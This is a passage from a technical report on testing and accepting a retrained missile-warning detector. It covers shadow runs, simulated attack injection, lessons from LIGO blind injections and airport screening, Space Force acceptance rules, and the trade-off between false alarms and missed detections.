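| June 2026 | Close to 30 ballistic missiles in about a day |

*Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), an official account, gives similar numbers for 2024, with more than 150 missiles in April and nearly 200 in October.

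Missile launches usually happen one at a time, so ordinary launches can't test how the system handles many at once, as these raids did. Crews of about six people worked on each track, and two people had to agree on it before a warning went out. In April the volume caused delays. Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess said that the system had provided the warning but "it wasn't good enough" because of latency, according to U.S. Space Force's *Space Force, Air Force leaders discuss Missile Defense Strategy*. Staff then shortened their reports, removed bottlenecks in the data systems and updated the software. By October one team had cut its processing time by more than 38%, Ayre reports. A shadow run during a raid should therefore measure how late the candidate's labels arrive, as well as whether they are right.

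*First Warning* also reports that 98% of the weapons fired in April were shot down or landed without effect. That figure measures the whole defense and doesn't show how many launches the satellites missed.

The raids differed from a nuclear attack on North America. The missiles flew a little over 1,000 miles, well short of intercontinental range, and in April the crews already expected Iran to retaliate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome* (2025) points out that China or Russia could fire far more missiles. They might also attack the satellites first. Whiting describes Chinese lasers, jammers and missiles intended to blind or destroy US satellites, and nothing in the public accounts of the raids suggests that Iran tried this.

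### Why one raid is not hundreds of tests

Suppose the candidate detects all 200 missiles in a raid. If it passes n independent tests without a miss, the 95% lower limit on its detection probability s is the value that satisfies

sⁿ = 0.05

For n = 200, the limit is 98.5%. But the 200 missiles flew on the same night, in view of the same satellites, and many were probably of the same few types. If the candidate detects one, it will probably detect the next for the same reasons. A single cloud bank or overloaded computer could also make it miss dozens.

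Survey statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. If m is the number of missiles in the raid and ρ is the correlation between the results for any two of them, then

effective number of tests = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, 200 missiles count as about 10 independent tests, and the lower limit falls to 74%. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as two tests, and the limit is 22%. A bigger raid hardly helps, since even 10,000 missiles with a correlation of 0.1 would count as only 10 tests. At the same correlation, ten raids of 20 missiles each, in unrelated conditions, would count as about 69 tests. Analysts can't estimate the correlation from a raid in which the candidate missed nothing, so they have to assume a value or use an estimate from raids with some misses.

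The two raids of 2024 aren't independent of each other either. Before the October raid, crews trained on data from April and developers changed the software. If developers also retrain a candidate on the April recordings, its performance on that raid is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

Each raid is a single test of whether the detector recognizes a coordinated attack, however many missiles the raid contains. Two successes in two independent raids would support only the claim that the detection probability is at least 22%, and only for raids like Iran's.

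### Space launches

Space launches are frequent and their operators publish the times, so they are useful for checking that the candidate doesn't mistake a satellite launch for a missile. On May 19, 2026, a Falcon 9 rocket carrying 24 satellites took off from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, and an unarmed Minuteman III missile followed from the same base just over four hours later, as Green-Lanchoney (2026) describes in *Vandenberg executes back-to-back space, ICBM launches as operations deputy marks final mission*. A detector that judges a rocket mainly by its launch site would probably confuse the two. Such tests should become more common, because according to Schiess (2026) in *FY27 National Security Space Programs*, launch rates at the US ranges have risen sharply and will probably keep rising.

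Space launches are weak evidence about attacks, since a space rocket has a different plume from a missile and heads for orbit. Training on them could even be dangerous, because the candidate might learn that anything heading for orbit is harmless. Whiting says China is developing a fractional orbital bombardment system, which would put a weapon into orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth once. A detector trained on thousands of satellite launches might label such a weapon "other launch".

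### Replaying recordings

Engineers can use replay to test a new version of the detector on the same recordings as the old one, so they can test even a week-old version on years of launches. If the candidate missed three launches in a raid, they can fix it and replay the recording to see whether it now detects them.

But recordings become outdated. When Iran attacked in 2024, Mission Delta 4 was still using the DSP satellites. Albon reported their retirement in 2026. Engineers could convert the old data to match what a newer satellite would have recorded, but they would have to estimate details that the old sensor never captured, which would make the replay partly a simulation.

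Engineers can also combine recordings. The FAA created aircraft conflicts for ERAM by shifting the times in recorded traffic, and a warning organization could shift 50 recorded launches to occur within two minutes. It could also alter the coordinates so that a test flight appears to head for North America, which would make "attack" the correct label. The edited recordings keep real plumes and sensor noise but lack effects that occur only when 50 missiles fly together, such as one plume hiding another. A careless edit can also create an impossible scene, such as one with sunlight from the wrong direction.

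### LIGO's blind injection

Injection adds an artificial signal to real data. Physicists have used it to test LIGO's search for gravitational waves, which no one had directly detected as of 2010. These waves are ripples in space from events such as the merger of two black holes. LIGO's observatories in Washington State and Louisiana look for them by measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors.

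The physicists at LIGO and its European partner, Virgo, agreed to a blind test during their run of 2009 and 2010. A small team could secretly move the mirrors as a real gravitational wave would, or do nothing, and would keep a record in a sealed envelope until the analysis was finished. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes an earlier exercise of this kind, in which the organizers hid even whether there were any simulated signals, to test the analysts' decisions as well as the software's performance.

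LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* describes a test in which scientists analyzed a fake signal without knowing it was fake. The LIGO and Virgo detectors picked up the signal on September 16, 2010. Scientists noticed it within about a minute and alerted astronomers, who pointed telescopes at the part of the sky it seemed to come from. After months of work, the two collaborations wrote a paper announcing a discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. They did not learn that the signal was fake until March 14, 2011.

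The analysts had also worked out how often noise alone would produce such a signal. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011) explain the method in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*. They shifted the data from one observatory relative to the other by every possible multiple of 5 seconds, so that any match between the two had to be an accident. This turned four months of data into the equivalent of 200,000 years of noise. Five accidental matches were at least as strong as the signal, or one every 40,000 years. Because they had searched in six categories, they divided that interval by six, which gave about one false alarm in 7,000 years.

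The exercise tested nearly the whole process, from the mirrors to the vote, but it couldn't measure how often LIGO would miss a signal. It was the only blind injection of its kind in the run, and one success in one test only supports a detection probability of at least 5%. To measure sensitivity, Abadie and colleagues used software to add many simulated signals with random masses, distances and directions to the recorded data, and counted how many the search found.

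The injection contained two errors because the secret team had used old software, which had an outdated model of the wave and a wrong sign at one detector. As a result, the analysts placed the event in the wrong part of the sky and concluded that two black holes had merged, when the team had meant to simulate a black hole merging with a neutron star. Once the analysts corrected for the errors, their analysis gave the right answers. If a warning detector assigns the wrong type to a simulated missile, engineers should likewise check the simulation before concluding that the detector is at fault.

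In an earlier exercise, one blind injection arrived while the ground near the Louisiana observatory was shaking. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that a data-quality rule had rejected that period, so the signal was missing from the final list of events. The analysts had planned to look for strong signals among the rejected data, but they learned about the injection before they did so. A missile-warning filter that discards data during glare could hide an attack in the same way, and injecting signals during glare would help test whether it does.

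Secret tests can also make people doubt real signals. LIGO's slides about the exercise (2017) describe the temptation to dismiss an event as a probable injection and get some sleep. One scientist recalls in LIGO's *New Territory* that when the first real wave arrived in September 2015, he immediately concluded that someone had run a test without marking it. That run had no blind injections, and by 2016 LIGO planned no more (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016, *Validating gravitational-wave detections*). A warning crew has only minutes to settle such doubts, while the physicists could take months, so unannounced fake attacks on live displays would be a bad idea even if nobody outside the room could see them. A shadow run avoids the problem because no crew sees the candidate's output.

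### Artificial weapons in real luggage

Airport security has the opposite problem from LIGO, with millions of bags and very few bombs. Its method, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners know that the machine does this, but not which images it will alter. The machine shows that the weapon was artificial if the screener flags the bag, and reports a miss if the screener lets it pass. Supervisors can then calculate a detection rate for each screener and each kind of weapon.

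Because the machine can insert pictures throughout a shift, the method provides far more data than LIGO's single blind signal, but it tests less of the process. The scanner never X-rays a real weapon, so the score doesn't measure whether it would produce a clear image of one. The method also doesn't test the physical search, because nobody has to find a bomb by hand. An inserted picture can look pasted on, and screeners who have worked with the same library for a year may recognize its pictures. A high detection rate also means little without the false alarm rate, since a screener who flags every bag will catch every artificial weapon.

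The artificial weapons also change how screeners behave. Psychologists have found that people searching for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. Frequent artificial weapons keep screeners alert, which is good for security, but the measured detection rate may be higher than it would be without them. This matters less for a classifier whose settings stay fixed however often targets appear, but it would matter if a warning organization applied the candidate's score to the crew.

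### Injecting attacks into a shadow run

A warning organization could combine the two methods by adding simulated plumes to the shadow side's copy of the live data, so that the artificial missiles appear against real clouds and glare. Engineers should run separate copies of both detectors to keep the injections out of the ordinary shadow log. They also have to keep the simulated data out of the live system, which NORAD failed to do in 1979.

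Test signals should be injected before any filter, just as the live data should be split before any filter. LIGO's engineers also inject signals physically, by pushing on the detector's mirrors, to check the simulated signals they add in software. In missile warning, only a real launch tests the satellite's telescope and its link to the ground, so ordinary launches would have to be used to check the simulated signals.

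Two other features of LIGO's equipment are worth copying. A light sensor records the force that the system applied to the mirror, which can differ from the force the engineers requested. The software also sets the strength of the channel for short test signals to zero when none is running, so that nothing leaks into the data. The sensor is useful because injection systems have faults of their own. Biwer and colleagues report that one at the Washington State observatory, which was meant to run continuously, sometimes cut out, and each sudden stop disturbed the signal at high frequencies. A similar glitch in a simulated plume could let a classifier distinguish it from a real one.

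The tests should include simulated harmless launches as well as attacks, so that a candidate can't pass by labeling every injected plume as an attack. If engineers also run the same injections through a copy of the baseline, they can measure how often the two detectors disagree on simulated attacks, which they can't learn from peacetime data.

### What 59 detected attacks prove

Before the tests begin, the organization has to define success. For example, it could require the candidate to label an attack correctly within 60 seconds of the first visible plume, and count a later label as a miss. It can then use the same formula as for the raid. If the candidate's true success rate were 95%, its chance of passing n independent tests without a miss would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 59 tests. For a true success rate of 99%, this takes 299 tests.

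| Result | Detection probability supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 59 of 59 | At least 95% |
| 92 of 93 | At least 95% |
| 299 of 299 | At least 99% |
| 472 of 473 | At least 99% |

Each result in the table is valid only if the organization fixed the number of tests in advance.

The 59 attacks must also be independent random draws from the range of attacks the claim covers. If they are small variations on one scenario, they may provide little more evidence than a single test. Since an opponent would choose the attack, a detection rate averaged over several kinds isn't enough. Showing 95% detection for each of five kinds of attack would take 59 simulations of each, or 295 in total.

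Even then, the result applies only to attacks like those in the simulation. Suppose experts think there is a 70% chance that a real attack would resemble them, and nothing is known about how the candidate would handle any other kind. In the worst case it would detect none of the others, so the 95% figure guarantees an overall detection probability of only

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.665

or 66.5%. This also assumes that the 95% figure is itself correct, which the tests support with 95% confidence but don't prove.

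Adding more simulations of the same kind hardly helps. With 299 successes in 299 tests, the guarantee rises to 69.3%, and no number of successes can take it above 70%. If better scenarios raised the chance that the simulations resemble real attacks from 70% to 80%, the original 59 tests would give a guarantee of 76%. Spending on a wider range of scenarios will therefore often improve the guarantee more than spending on repeated tests.

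The worst case may be too pessimistic. If the candidate detected half of the unfamiliar attacks, the overall figure would be 81.5%. But someone would have to justify assuming half, and the 70% is also a judgment, since no test can measure it. New missile types and decoys are among the reasons to keep that figure well below 100%, because the simulator can reproduce them only as well as intelligence agencies understand them.

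### Checking the simulator against real launches

The Space Force already simulates attacks for training. Schiess describes SWORD, the simulation engine used in exercises for more than 300 people, and says the service is adding models of foreign threats with help from the intelligence agencies. US testers have also used simulations and playbacks on SBIRS. But a simulator can be good enough for training crews, who may only need a believable track on a screen, and still be unsuitable for testing a classifier, because the classifier may react to details of brightness and noise that no person would notice.

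Engineers can check a simulator against recorded launches that its developers have never seen. They enter each launch's missile type, site, time, weather and satellite position, and the simulator produces an artificial version of the launch. They then compare this version with the recording, starting with how the plume brightens and fades and how much noise surrounds it.

Engineers next run the candidate on the real and simulated versions of each launch. Suppose it detects 90 of 100 real launches and 92 of the simulated ones, including six of the ten it missed in reality. The simulator would then have left out whatever made those six hard to detect, and the similar totals would be partly luck. Engineers should look for the missing causes, such as thin cloud or a late sensor message, before they use the simulator to estimate a miss rate.

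Another useful check is to train a separate classifier to tell real launches from simulated ones. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no obvious difference between them. If its AUC is 0.95, the simulated data differ from the real data in some way that the candidate could also have learned. The difference might be harmless, such as a file format, or it might matter, such as an unnaturally smooth plume.

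Engineers also need to know how well the simulator works outside the conditions they used to adjust it. They could adjust it on single launches only and then use it to reproduce the raid of April 2024. If the real raid caused delays or merged tracks that the simulated one did not, the simulator can't yet be trusted with many missiles at once. If the two match, that is good evidence that the simulator works for raids of about that size, but a strike with a thousand intercontinental missiles would still be far beyond anything in the recordings.

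Where no recording exists, engineers can vary the simulation inputs they are least sure of. If the candidate detects all 59 simulated attacks at the estimated plume brightness but misses half of them when the plumes are 20% dimmer, the result depends heavily on an intelligence estimate. The organization should report both detection rates.

### Keeping test scenarios out of training

If developers have seen the test scenarios, a candidate may get a perfect score only because it has memorized them. Retraining after each failure until a version passes is as misleading here as it is with clean shadow runs. If ten versions that each detect 95% of attacks take the 59 tests and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one detects every attack is 39%. A separate team should keep the scenarios, tell developers only whether the candidate passed, and replace the scenarios after each use.

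The team should withhold whole types of scenario from training, such as every attack from submarines, and produce some of the tests with a different simulator. Withholding a random share of the simulated attacks isn't enough, because training and test sets from the same simulator share its mistakes, and a candidate that has learned to recognize the simulator's smooth plumes will pass easily. The outdated wave model in LIGO's injection shows how easily one team's software can contain an error that others would have avoided.

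This matters more because the training data also lacks real attacks. Developers have to teach the candidate the "attack" label with simulated or edited examples, and the companies that work with the Space Force's infrared laboratory start from synthetic data. Research on radar images gives a sense of how hard this is. The SAMPLE data set, released by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, pairs real radar images of ten military vehicles with computer-generated images of the same vehicles. Classifiers trained only on the generated images generally do worse on the real ones. Adding noise and distortion during training, or including some real images, can recover much of the loss.

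That is encouraging for ordinary launches, because developers have thousands of real recordings to mix in. They have no recordings of real attacks, so they can't measure how much accuracy the candidate would lose on one. Sorting ten known vehicles is also easier than recognizing an attack designed to be hard to detect. Comparing the candidate's accuracy on simulated and real ordinary launches is still worthwhile. If it does much worse on real test flights than on simulated ones, nobody should trust its score on simulated attacks.

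## Moving the candidate into live use: trial periods, conditions and fallback

After a candidate does well in a shadow run and on simulated attacks, someone still has to decide whether to give it operational authority, although nobody has seen how it performs in a real attack. The US Space Force has a formal process for accepting new systems, and missile-warning units have gone through versions of it several times while replacing their ground systems.

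### From testing to acceptance

The latest rules are in Combat Forces Command's *HQ CFC Guidance Memorandum to SPFI 13-604_SPOCSUP, System Acceptance, 2 May 2025* (2026). This July 2026 memorandum amends a supplement that the command issued in May 2025, when it was called Space Operations Command. The supplement expands on a 2023 Space Force instruction.

Testers first check whether the system meets its design requirements and is effective in use. At the fielding decision, the command that will run the system then takes it over from the organization that bought it. The operating unit becomes responsible for it day to day, but shouldn't yet use it in operations directed by a combatant command, such as Strategic Command. In the meantime, the unit trains on the system, rehearses missions and runs a trial period.

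The official who will decide on acceptance also sets the length of the trial. A panel that includes the unit, the developers and the testers meets before the trial to check readiness and again at the end to review the results. The official can approve entry on conditions that engineers must meet before the trial begins, such as checking the software after installing it. For a low-risk change with a short trial (the rules give 72 hours as an example), the official may waive the second meeting and write the exit conditions into the entry memorandum. This shortcut would be a poor fit for a retrained warning detector, because three days without a false alarm prove very little about its false-alarm rate.

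At the end, the official can accept the system, reject it, or accept it with "liens". A lien is a formal record that the system doesn't meet one of the acceptance criteria. Since July 2026, each lien has had to describe the operational impact, name someone responsible for the repair, and include a plan with milestones, funding and a final date. Only the official who accepted the system, or someone they delegate, can close the lien. If the repair runs more than 30 days late, the person responsible has to request an extension and justify the delay.

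The memorandum includes a sample lien for a display that tracks friendly forces. The display froze with more than 500 units on screen, although the criterion was 1,000 tracks, and operators had to restart it. According to the sample, the display is unsuitable for a major war until engineers fix it, so a lien can evidently cover a serious weakness in a system already in service. A warning detector could have a similar fault, working well on single launches but failing in a large raid.

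If approvers accept a candidate with a lien, the lien needs a final date. Nobody can set a date by which a real attack will supply evidence that the candidate can detect one. Approvers could instead write a lien that requires the candidate to detect 59 of 59 new simulated attacks by June. Closing that lien would show that the candidate had passed the test, but not that the simulations were realistic.

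### Is retraining a modification or maintenance?

The same rules require an acceptance decision for any modification, meaning a change to hardware or software that adds or removes a capability, improves performance, or alters the system's function or interfaces. They exempt maintenance-funded work that preserves "a previously established performance" through routine, recurring actions, such as installing software patches.

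Suppose developers retrain a detector every quarter on the latest data, only to keep its error rates from rising as the satellites age. They could argue that this is maintenance, because the work is routine and isn't meant to add anything. They could also point out that if every version needed an 80-day trial, the unit would spend 80 of every 91 days in trials.

The case for calling retraining a modification is stronger. Retraining the detector to give fewer false alarms is meant to improve performance, which is part of the definition of a modification. Training it to recognize hypersonic gliders adds a capability, and adapting it to a new satellite may change an interface. Even if the developers intend only to preserve performance, the exemption applies only if the work actually does so, and peacetime data can't show that the detection probability is unchanged.

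The rules don't mention machine learning. They leave the program manager, a headquarters directorate and the operating unit to agree on how to classify a change, and all three might prefer the classification with less paperwork. A standing rule that treats every retraining of a detector with operational authority as a modification would be safer.

The classification also affects how much evidence approvers ask for. Combat Forces Command lists 30 items to consider for a new system or major upgrade, but only eight for a modification that sustains an existing one. The eight include test results, crew training and "overall confidence" that the change "causes no degradation to the system/mission". Taken literally, that last criterion is very demanding for a retrained detector, because neither detection nor false alarms could get worse. By default, the commander or deputy commander of the unit's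 parent organization, such as Mission Delta 4, can approve a permanent modification. Headquarters can take over high-risk decisions, and a detector that feeds nuclear warning seems a clear case for doing so.

These decisions will recur. The program manager of FORGE, the new missile-warning ground system, told Sodders that "by design we should never be done".

### What changes when a trial begins

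A trial period has safeguards, but unlike in a shadow run, the system is "performing its operational mission", so a false alarm can reach people who might act on it.

The rules don't make it entirely clear how far a trial can extend into live use. Missile warning serves the combatant commands around the clock, but a unit generally can't use a system on trial for operations directed by those commands. The operations staff can grant an exception when the trial couldn't otherwise go ahead, for example when a new ground system has to control satellites already in service. The trial plan for a warning detector should therefore state exactly which of the detector's reports may leave the operations floor and who has to check them first.

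The unit also needs a fallback procedure, and Combat Forces Command requires the entry memorandum to record the procedure and how long it takes. The official in charge of acceptance can always order a fallback, and the rules suggest considering whether to give that power to someone closer to operations, such as the crew commander.

The crew commander should probably have the authority to switch back to the certified baseline. A baseline that takes 20 minutes to restart could be useless in a real attack, when the whole warning time might be shorter than that. If the baseline runs throughout the trial, the crew can switch to it in seconds.

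Deciding what should trigger the fallback is harder. The rules mention catastrophic failures, such as one that critically restricts a unit's readiness for combat. A crash would be obvious, but if the candidate fails to recognize an attack, the crew sees nothing unusual. The unit therefore needs triggers that work in peacetime, such as the candidate missing a test flight that radar confirms, or producing a label more than a minute late.

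A trigger can also be too sensitive. If the unit falls back after three false alarms in one calendar week, a candidate that averages 20 independent false alarms a year would cause a fallback by chance in about 8% of 80-day trials. That may be acceptable, since a needless fallback does little harm if the baseline is running, but the unit should investigate before rejecting the candidate.

### How SBIRS and FORGE entered service

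The public record of past changeovers gives dates and general verdicts but no error rates.

| Changeover | Trial period | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| SBIRS with its first geosynchronous satellite | September 27 to November 27, 2012, and April 15 to May 17, 2013 | May 17, 2013 |
| SBIRS Block 10 ground system | Held alongside an evaluation from June 12 to August 30, 2016 | Planned for November 2016 |
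| FORGE framework | Before acceptance, using real events | April 2024 |
| FORGE data processing | Not described in the official announcements | September 23, 2025 |

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that when the first of these trials began, operators were to feed live data from the new satellite's scanning sensor into the military's operational networks for the first time. This plan went well beyond shadow mode. The Air Force, which ran missile warning before the Space Force existed, expected to finish that fall.

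According to the 2012 report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, the system detected and reported every real and simulated missile event during the test periods. But the evaluation left one problem unresolved, which affected the system's suitability for everyday use and whose details are classified. The Air Force held a second trial of about a month and accepted the system on the trial's last day, the following May, as DOT&E reported in 2013. Strategic Command certified it separately for warning and attack assessment three months later.

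The episode suggests that a perfect detection record doesn't guarantee acceptance, and that a nuclear-warning system may need further approval after the service accepts it. The detection record is hard to interpret because the public reports don't give the number of events or explain how testers knew the system had missed none.

The Block 10 changeover is the best public model for testing a candidate beside a baseline. Live messages reached the new control center in January 2016. Operators then moved control of the SBIRS and DSP satellites there from three older sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SBIRS, DSP Satellites Transferred to New Ground System*. The old ground system kept running in parallel during the 80-day evaluation. DOT&E reports that the evaluators used real events, simulated sensor data and playbacks of recorded events.

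The new system was already controlling the satellites, and the evaluation coincided with a trial period of operational use, so this was not a shadow run. Outsiders can't tell how often the old and new systems disagreed because DOT&E put the detailed results in a classified report. Two of DOT&E's three public recommendations concerned cybersecurity, which comparing two detectors' labels doesn't test.

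In 2019, testers of the next SBIRS upgrade, Block 20, could not imitate some of the newer threats, and DOT&E warned that this would make it harder to judge how the system would perform against them. Early results were good overall, although the system fell short of its performance goals on some measures.

Less is public about FORGE. According to the official statement that SatNews reprinted, the framework performed "in family with the legacy system" in the trial before April 2024, which presumably means about as well as the old system. The second acceptance, in September 2025, is the closer parallel to replacing a detector because that delivery contained the new data-processing software, but the announcements from Space Operations Command and Space Systems Command give no such comparison.

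### What each readiness claim needs

Approvers will find it easier to judge the candidate if they separate the claims its supporters make.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a sealed shadow run contributes |
|---|---|---|
| It runs stably | Months of operation with every outage logged, plus overload tests | Most of the evidence for ordinary conditions |
| It reports in time | Delays measured in quiet periods and during large raids | Good evidence for ordinary launches, and for raids if any occur |
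| It gives few false alarms | A long record that covers all seasons and sensor conditions | A direct measurement, with limits that depend on the length of the run |
| It detects attacks | New simulated attacks from a simulator checked against real launches | Signs of faults, but no detection rate |
| Crews use it well | Drills and a trial period in which crews see its outputs | Nothing |

A good result in one row can't make up for a missing result in another.

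### Crews who have never seen the candidate

The log of a sealed shadow run can show that the candidate labeled a launch correctly in four seconds, but not how long a tired crew member would take to understand the label or whether they would believe it.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) argues that the spread of AI makes it more important than ever to measure how usable systems are and how much workload, fatigue and frustration they cause, and that surveys are often the only way to do this. The Block 20 testers used questionnaires, interviews and observation, which can reveal a confusing display but are weak evidence of whether a crew would dismiss a believable false alarm.

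A trial period helps, but it may be too short. A candidate that averages 20 false alarms a year has only a 15% chance of producing one in 72 hours. In 80 days it would produce about four, and some crews might see none of them. If it averages only one false alarm a year that is hard to dismiss, an 80-day trial has about a 20% chance of including one.

Drills can fill much of this gap. The organization could collect the candidate's false alarms from the shadow run and replay them to crews, mixed with ordinary launches and simulated attacks. Evaluators would then count how many false alarms each crew passed on and how many attacks it dismissed. The crews would know it was a drill, so they would probably do somewhat better than in real life.

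The crew's performance can reverse the result of the shadow comparison. Suppose crews stop 99% of the baseline's 45 false alarms in the earlier invented year. Then 0.45 a year get past them. Now suppose one of the candidate's 20 looks like a single missile on a realistic path and has a 50% chance of getting past the crew, while crews stop 99% of the other 19. The expected number that get past is

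0.5 + 19 × 0.01 = 0.69 per year

The candidate would give fewer than half as many false alarms as the baseline, but about 50% more would reach the command centers.

Approvers can't predict from the candidate's error rates how much crews will trust its alarms. If it rarely gives a false alarm, crews may take each alarm more seriously and check it less, but they may also be slow to believe a real one because almost every alarm they have ever seen was false.

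### When fewer false alarms are worth a possible loss in detection

Promoting the candidate would exchange a gain that the organization has measured for a loss that it can't measure. Suppose the candidate gives 25 fewer false alarms a year, the chance of an attack in a given year is 0.001, and the candidate's detection probability might be lower than the baseline's by 0.02. The expected number of additional missed attacks is

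0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002 per year

If a missed attack costs M and a false alarm costs F, promotion pays only if the savings exceed the added risk:

25 × F > 0.00002 × M, so M / F < 25 / 0.00002 = 1,250,000

A missed attack would have to be less than 1.25 million times as harmful as a false alarm. The shadow run measures only the first of the three inputs, and not very precisely. The table shows how this break-even ratio changes when one input changes.

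| Change to the example | Promotion pays if a miss costs less than |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25 million false alarms |
| 10 fewer false alarms a year instead of 25 | 500,000 false alarms |
| 40 fewer false alarms a year | 2 million false alarms |
| A yearly chance of attack of 0.01 | 125,000 false alarms |
| A loss in detection of 0.001 | 25 million false alarms |
| No loss in detection | Any number of false alarms |

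The rough 95% interval from the earlier comparison was 10 to 40 fewer false alarms, so uncertainty in that measurement changes the answer by a factor of four. The other two inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Better simulated attacks would narrow the range for the loss in detection, but a longer shadow run would not.

Whether 1.25 million is a high or low bar depends on what a false alarm does. If each one only takes up ten minutes of a crew's time, 1.25 million of them amount to about 24 years of continuous work for one crew. Missing a nuclear attack is surely worse than that, so the organization should keep the baseline.

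Whether to promote the candidate can also depend on the risk that a false alarm might start a war. Let q be the chance that a false alarm leads to a disaster as bad as a missed attack, and M the harm from a missed attack. The expected harm from a false alarm is then at least q × M, and promotion is worthwhile if q is greater than 1 in 1.25 million. Nobody knows q. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not lead to war, but so few cases can't show whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

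If radars still detect the attack, M is only the harm from losing perhaps ten minutes of warning. That makes promoting the candidate more attractive, as long as the radars are working and the attack comes from a direction they cover.

The calculation shows what approvers are assuming, but they still have to make the decision. Anyone who supports promotion because of the 25 false alarms must believe either that the loss in detection is very small or that false alarms are dangerous in themselves.

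### Replacement, combination or limited authority

The candidate can fully replace the baseline, or the two detectors can share authority. In the invented year, both detectors gave a false alarm on five events, only the baseline did on 40, and only the candidate did on 15. To compare the options, suppose also that both would detect 91% of attacks, only the baseline would detect another 4%, and only the candidate another 2%. The candidate's detection probability would then be 93%, two percentage points below the baseline's 95%.

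| What triggers an alarm | False alarms a year | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline | 45 | 95% |
| The candidate | 20 | 93% |
| Either detector | 60 | 97% |
| Both together | 5 | 91% |

With the same 0.001 chance of attack, requiring both detectors to agree is the best option if a miss is less than 750,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Using the candidate alone is best between 750,000 and 1 million, and above that it is best to let either detector raise the alarm. Using the baseline alone is never best in this example, although that depends on the invented detection figures. If the candidate detected no attacks that the baseline misses, letting either detector raise the alarm would add 15 false alarms a year without detecting any more attacks.

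The either-detector rule has a strong advantage for an organization that worries most about missed attacks, because it can't detect fewer attacks than the baseline does now, whatever the candidate's detection probability turns out to be. But it produces more false alarms, and crews who tire of them may start dismissing real warnings.

Limited authority confines the candidate to tasks where a mistake would do less harm. FORGE has been introduced this way. Its framework first served a center at Buckley that provides battlespace awareness and technical intelligence. The processing software went to a squadron at the same base and an intelligence unit, and the strategic mission, which Sodders calls "no-fail", was to come later. A retrained detector could begin with warnings about short-range missiles in a theater of war, where frequent real launches would give crews experience with it. But commanders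 accept more false reports in theater warning, so success there wouldn't show that the candidate is ready for strategic warning.

Another form of limited authority would show the candidate's result beside each baseline alarm but not let the candidate cancel the alarm. When only the baseline reported an attack, the display would show that the candidate had not, and the crew would recheck the data. In theory, every baseline warning would still reach the crew.

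This could be riskier than it looks. In the example, the crew would see 40 such comments on false alarms each year. The expected number on real attacks would be 0.001 × 0.04, or 0.00004 a year, so the candidate would be wrong about once in a million comments. In the crews' experience its doubts would always be justified, so they might stop checking, which would give the candidate a veto that nobody had approved. Drills should therefore include simulated attacks on which the candidate is wrong.

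In a crisis, commanders may want to use the candidate before it has been accepted. The rules allow "early use" of a system that is still in development if a combatant command needs it and the Space Force's chief operations officer approves. The system must still pass acceptance afterward. Early use at least makes someone responsible for the decision, which is better than the crew informally consulting the shadow log.

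### Keeping the old detector after the changeover

If the organization chooses full replacement, it can keep the baseline running in shadow mode. The candidate then has operational authority, and engineers record the baseline's outputs without showing them to the crew. If the baseline detects a launch that the candidate missed and radar confirms it, the engineers have found a fault that might also affect detection of an attack. The baseline is also ready to take over if the candidate fails.

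Keeping the old system available as a fallback is probably the best arrangement for the first year or two after a replacement. It needs computers, maintenance and people who still know how to operate the old software. The crew should practice switching back, because even a well-planned fallback can fail if nobody has tried it for a year.

Old systems sometimes have to stay in service longer than planned. In 2016, DOT&E expected replacements for the mobile ground stations that back up the fixed missile-warning sites to arrive in late 2019. The old stations were to remain in use until then. The Space Force accepted the replacement on April 25, 2025, according to Space Systems Command's *USSF reinforces resilience of National missile warning architecture*. The FORGE program planned for delay by arranging an interim ground system for the next generation of warning satellites. That ground system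 will later become part of FORGE (DefenseScoop, 2025).

A baseline can't remain a good fallback forever, because the satellites it depends on will eventually go out of service. A detector that relied on the DSP satellites, for example, would still start on command today, but it would be missing part of its input. Engineers should therefore retest the baseline on recorded launches and simulated attacks after each change of satellites, and tell the crew commander when it is no longer safe to fall back on.
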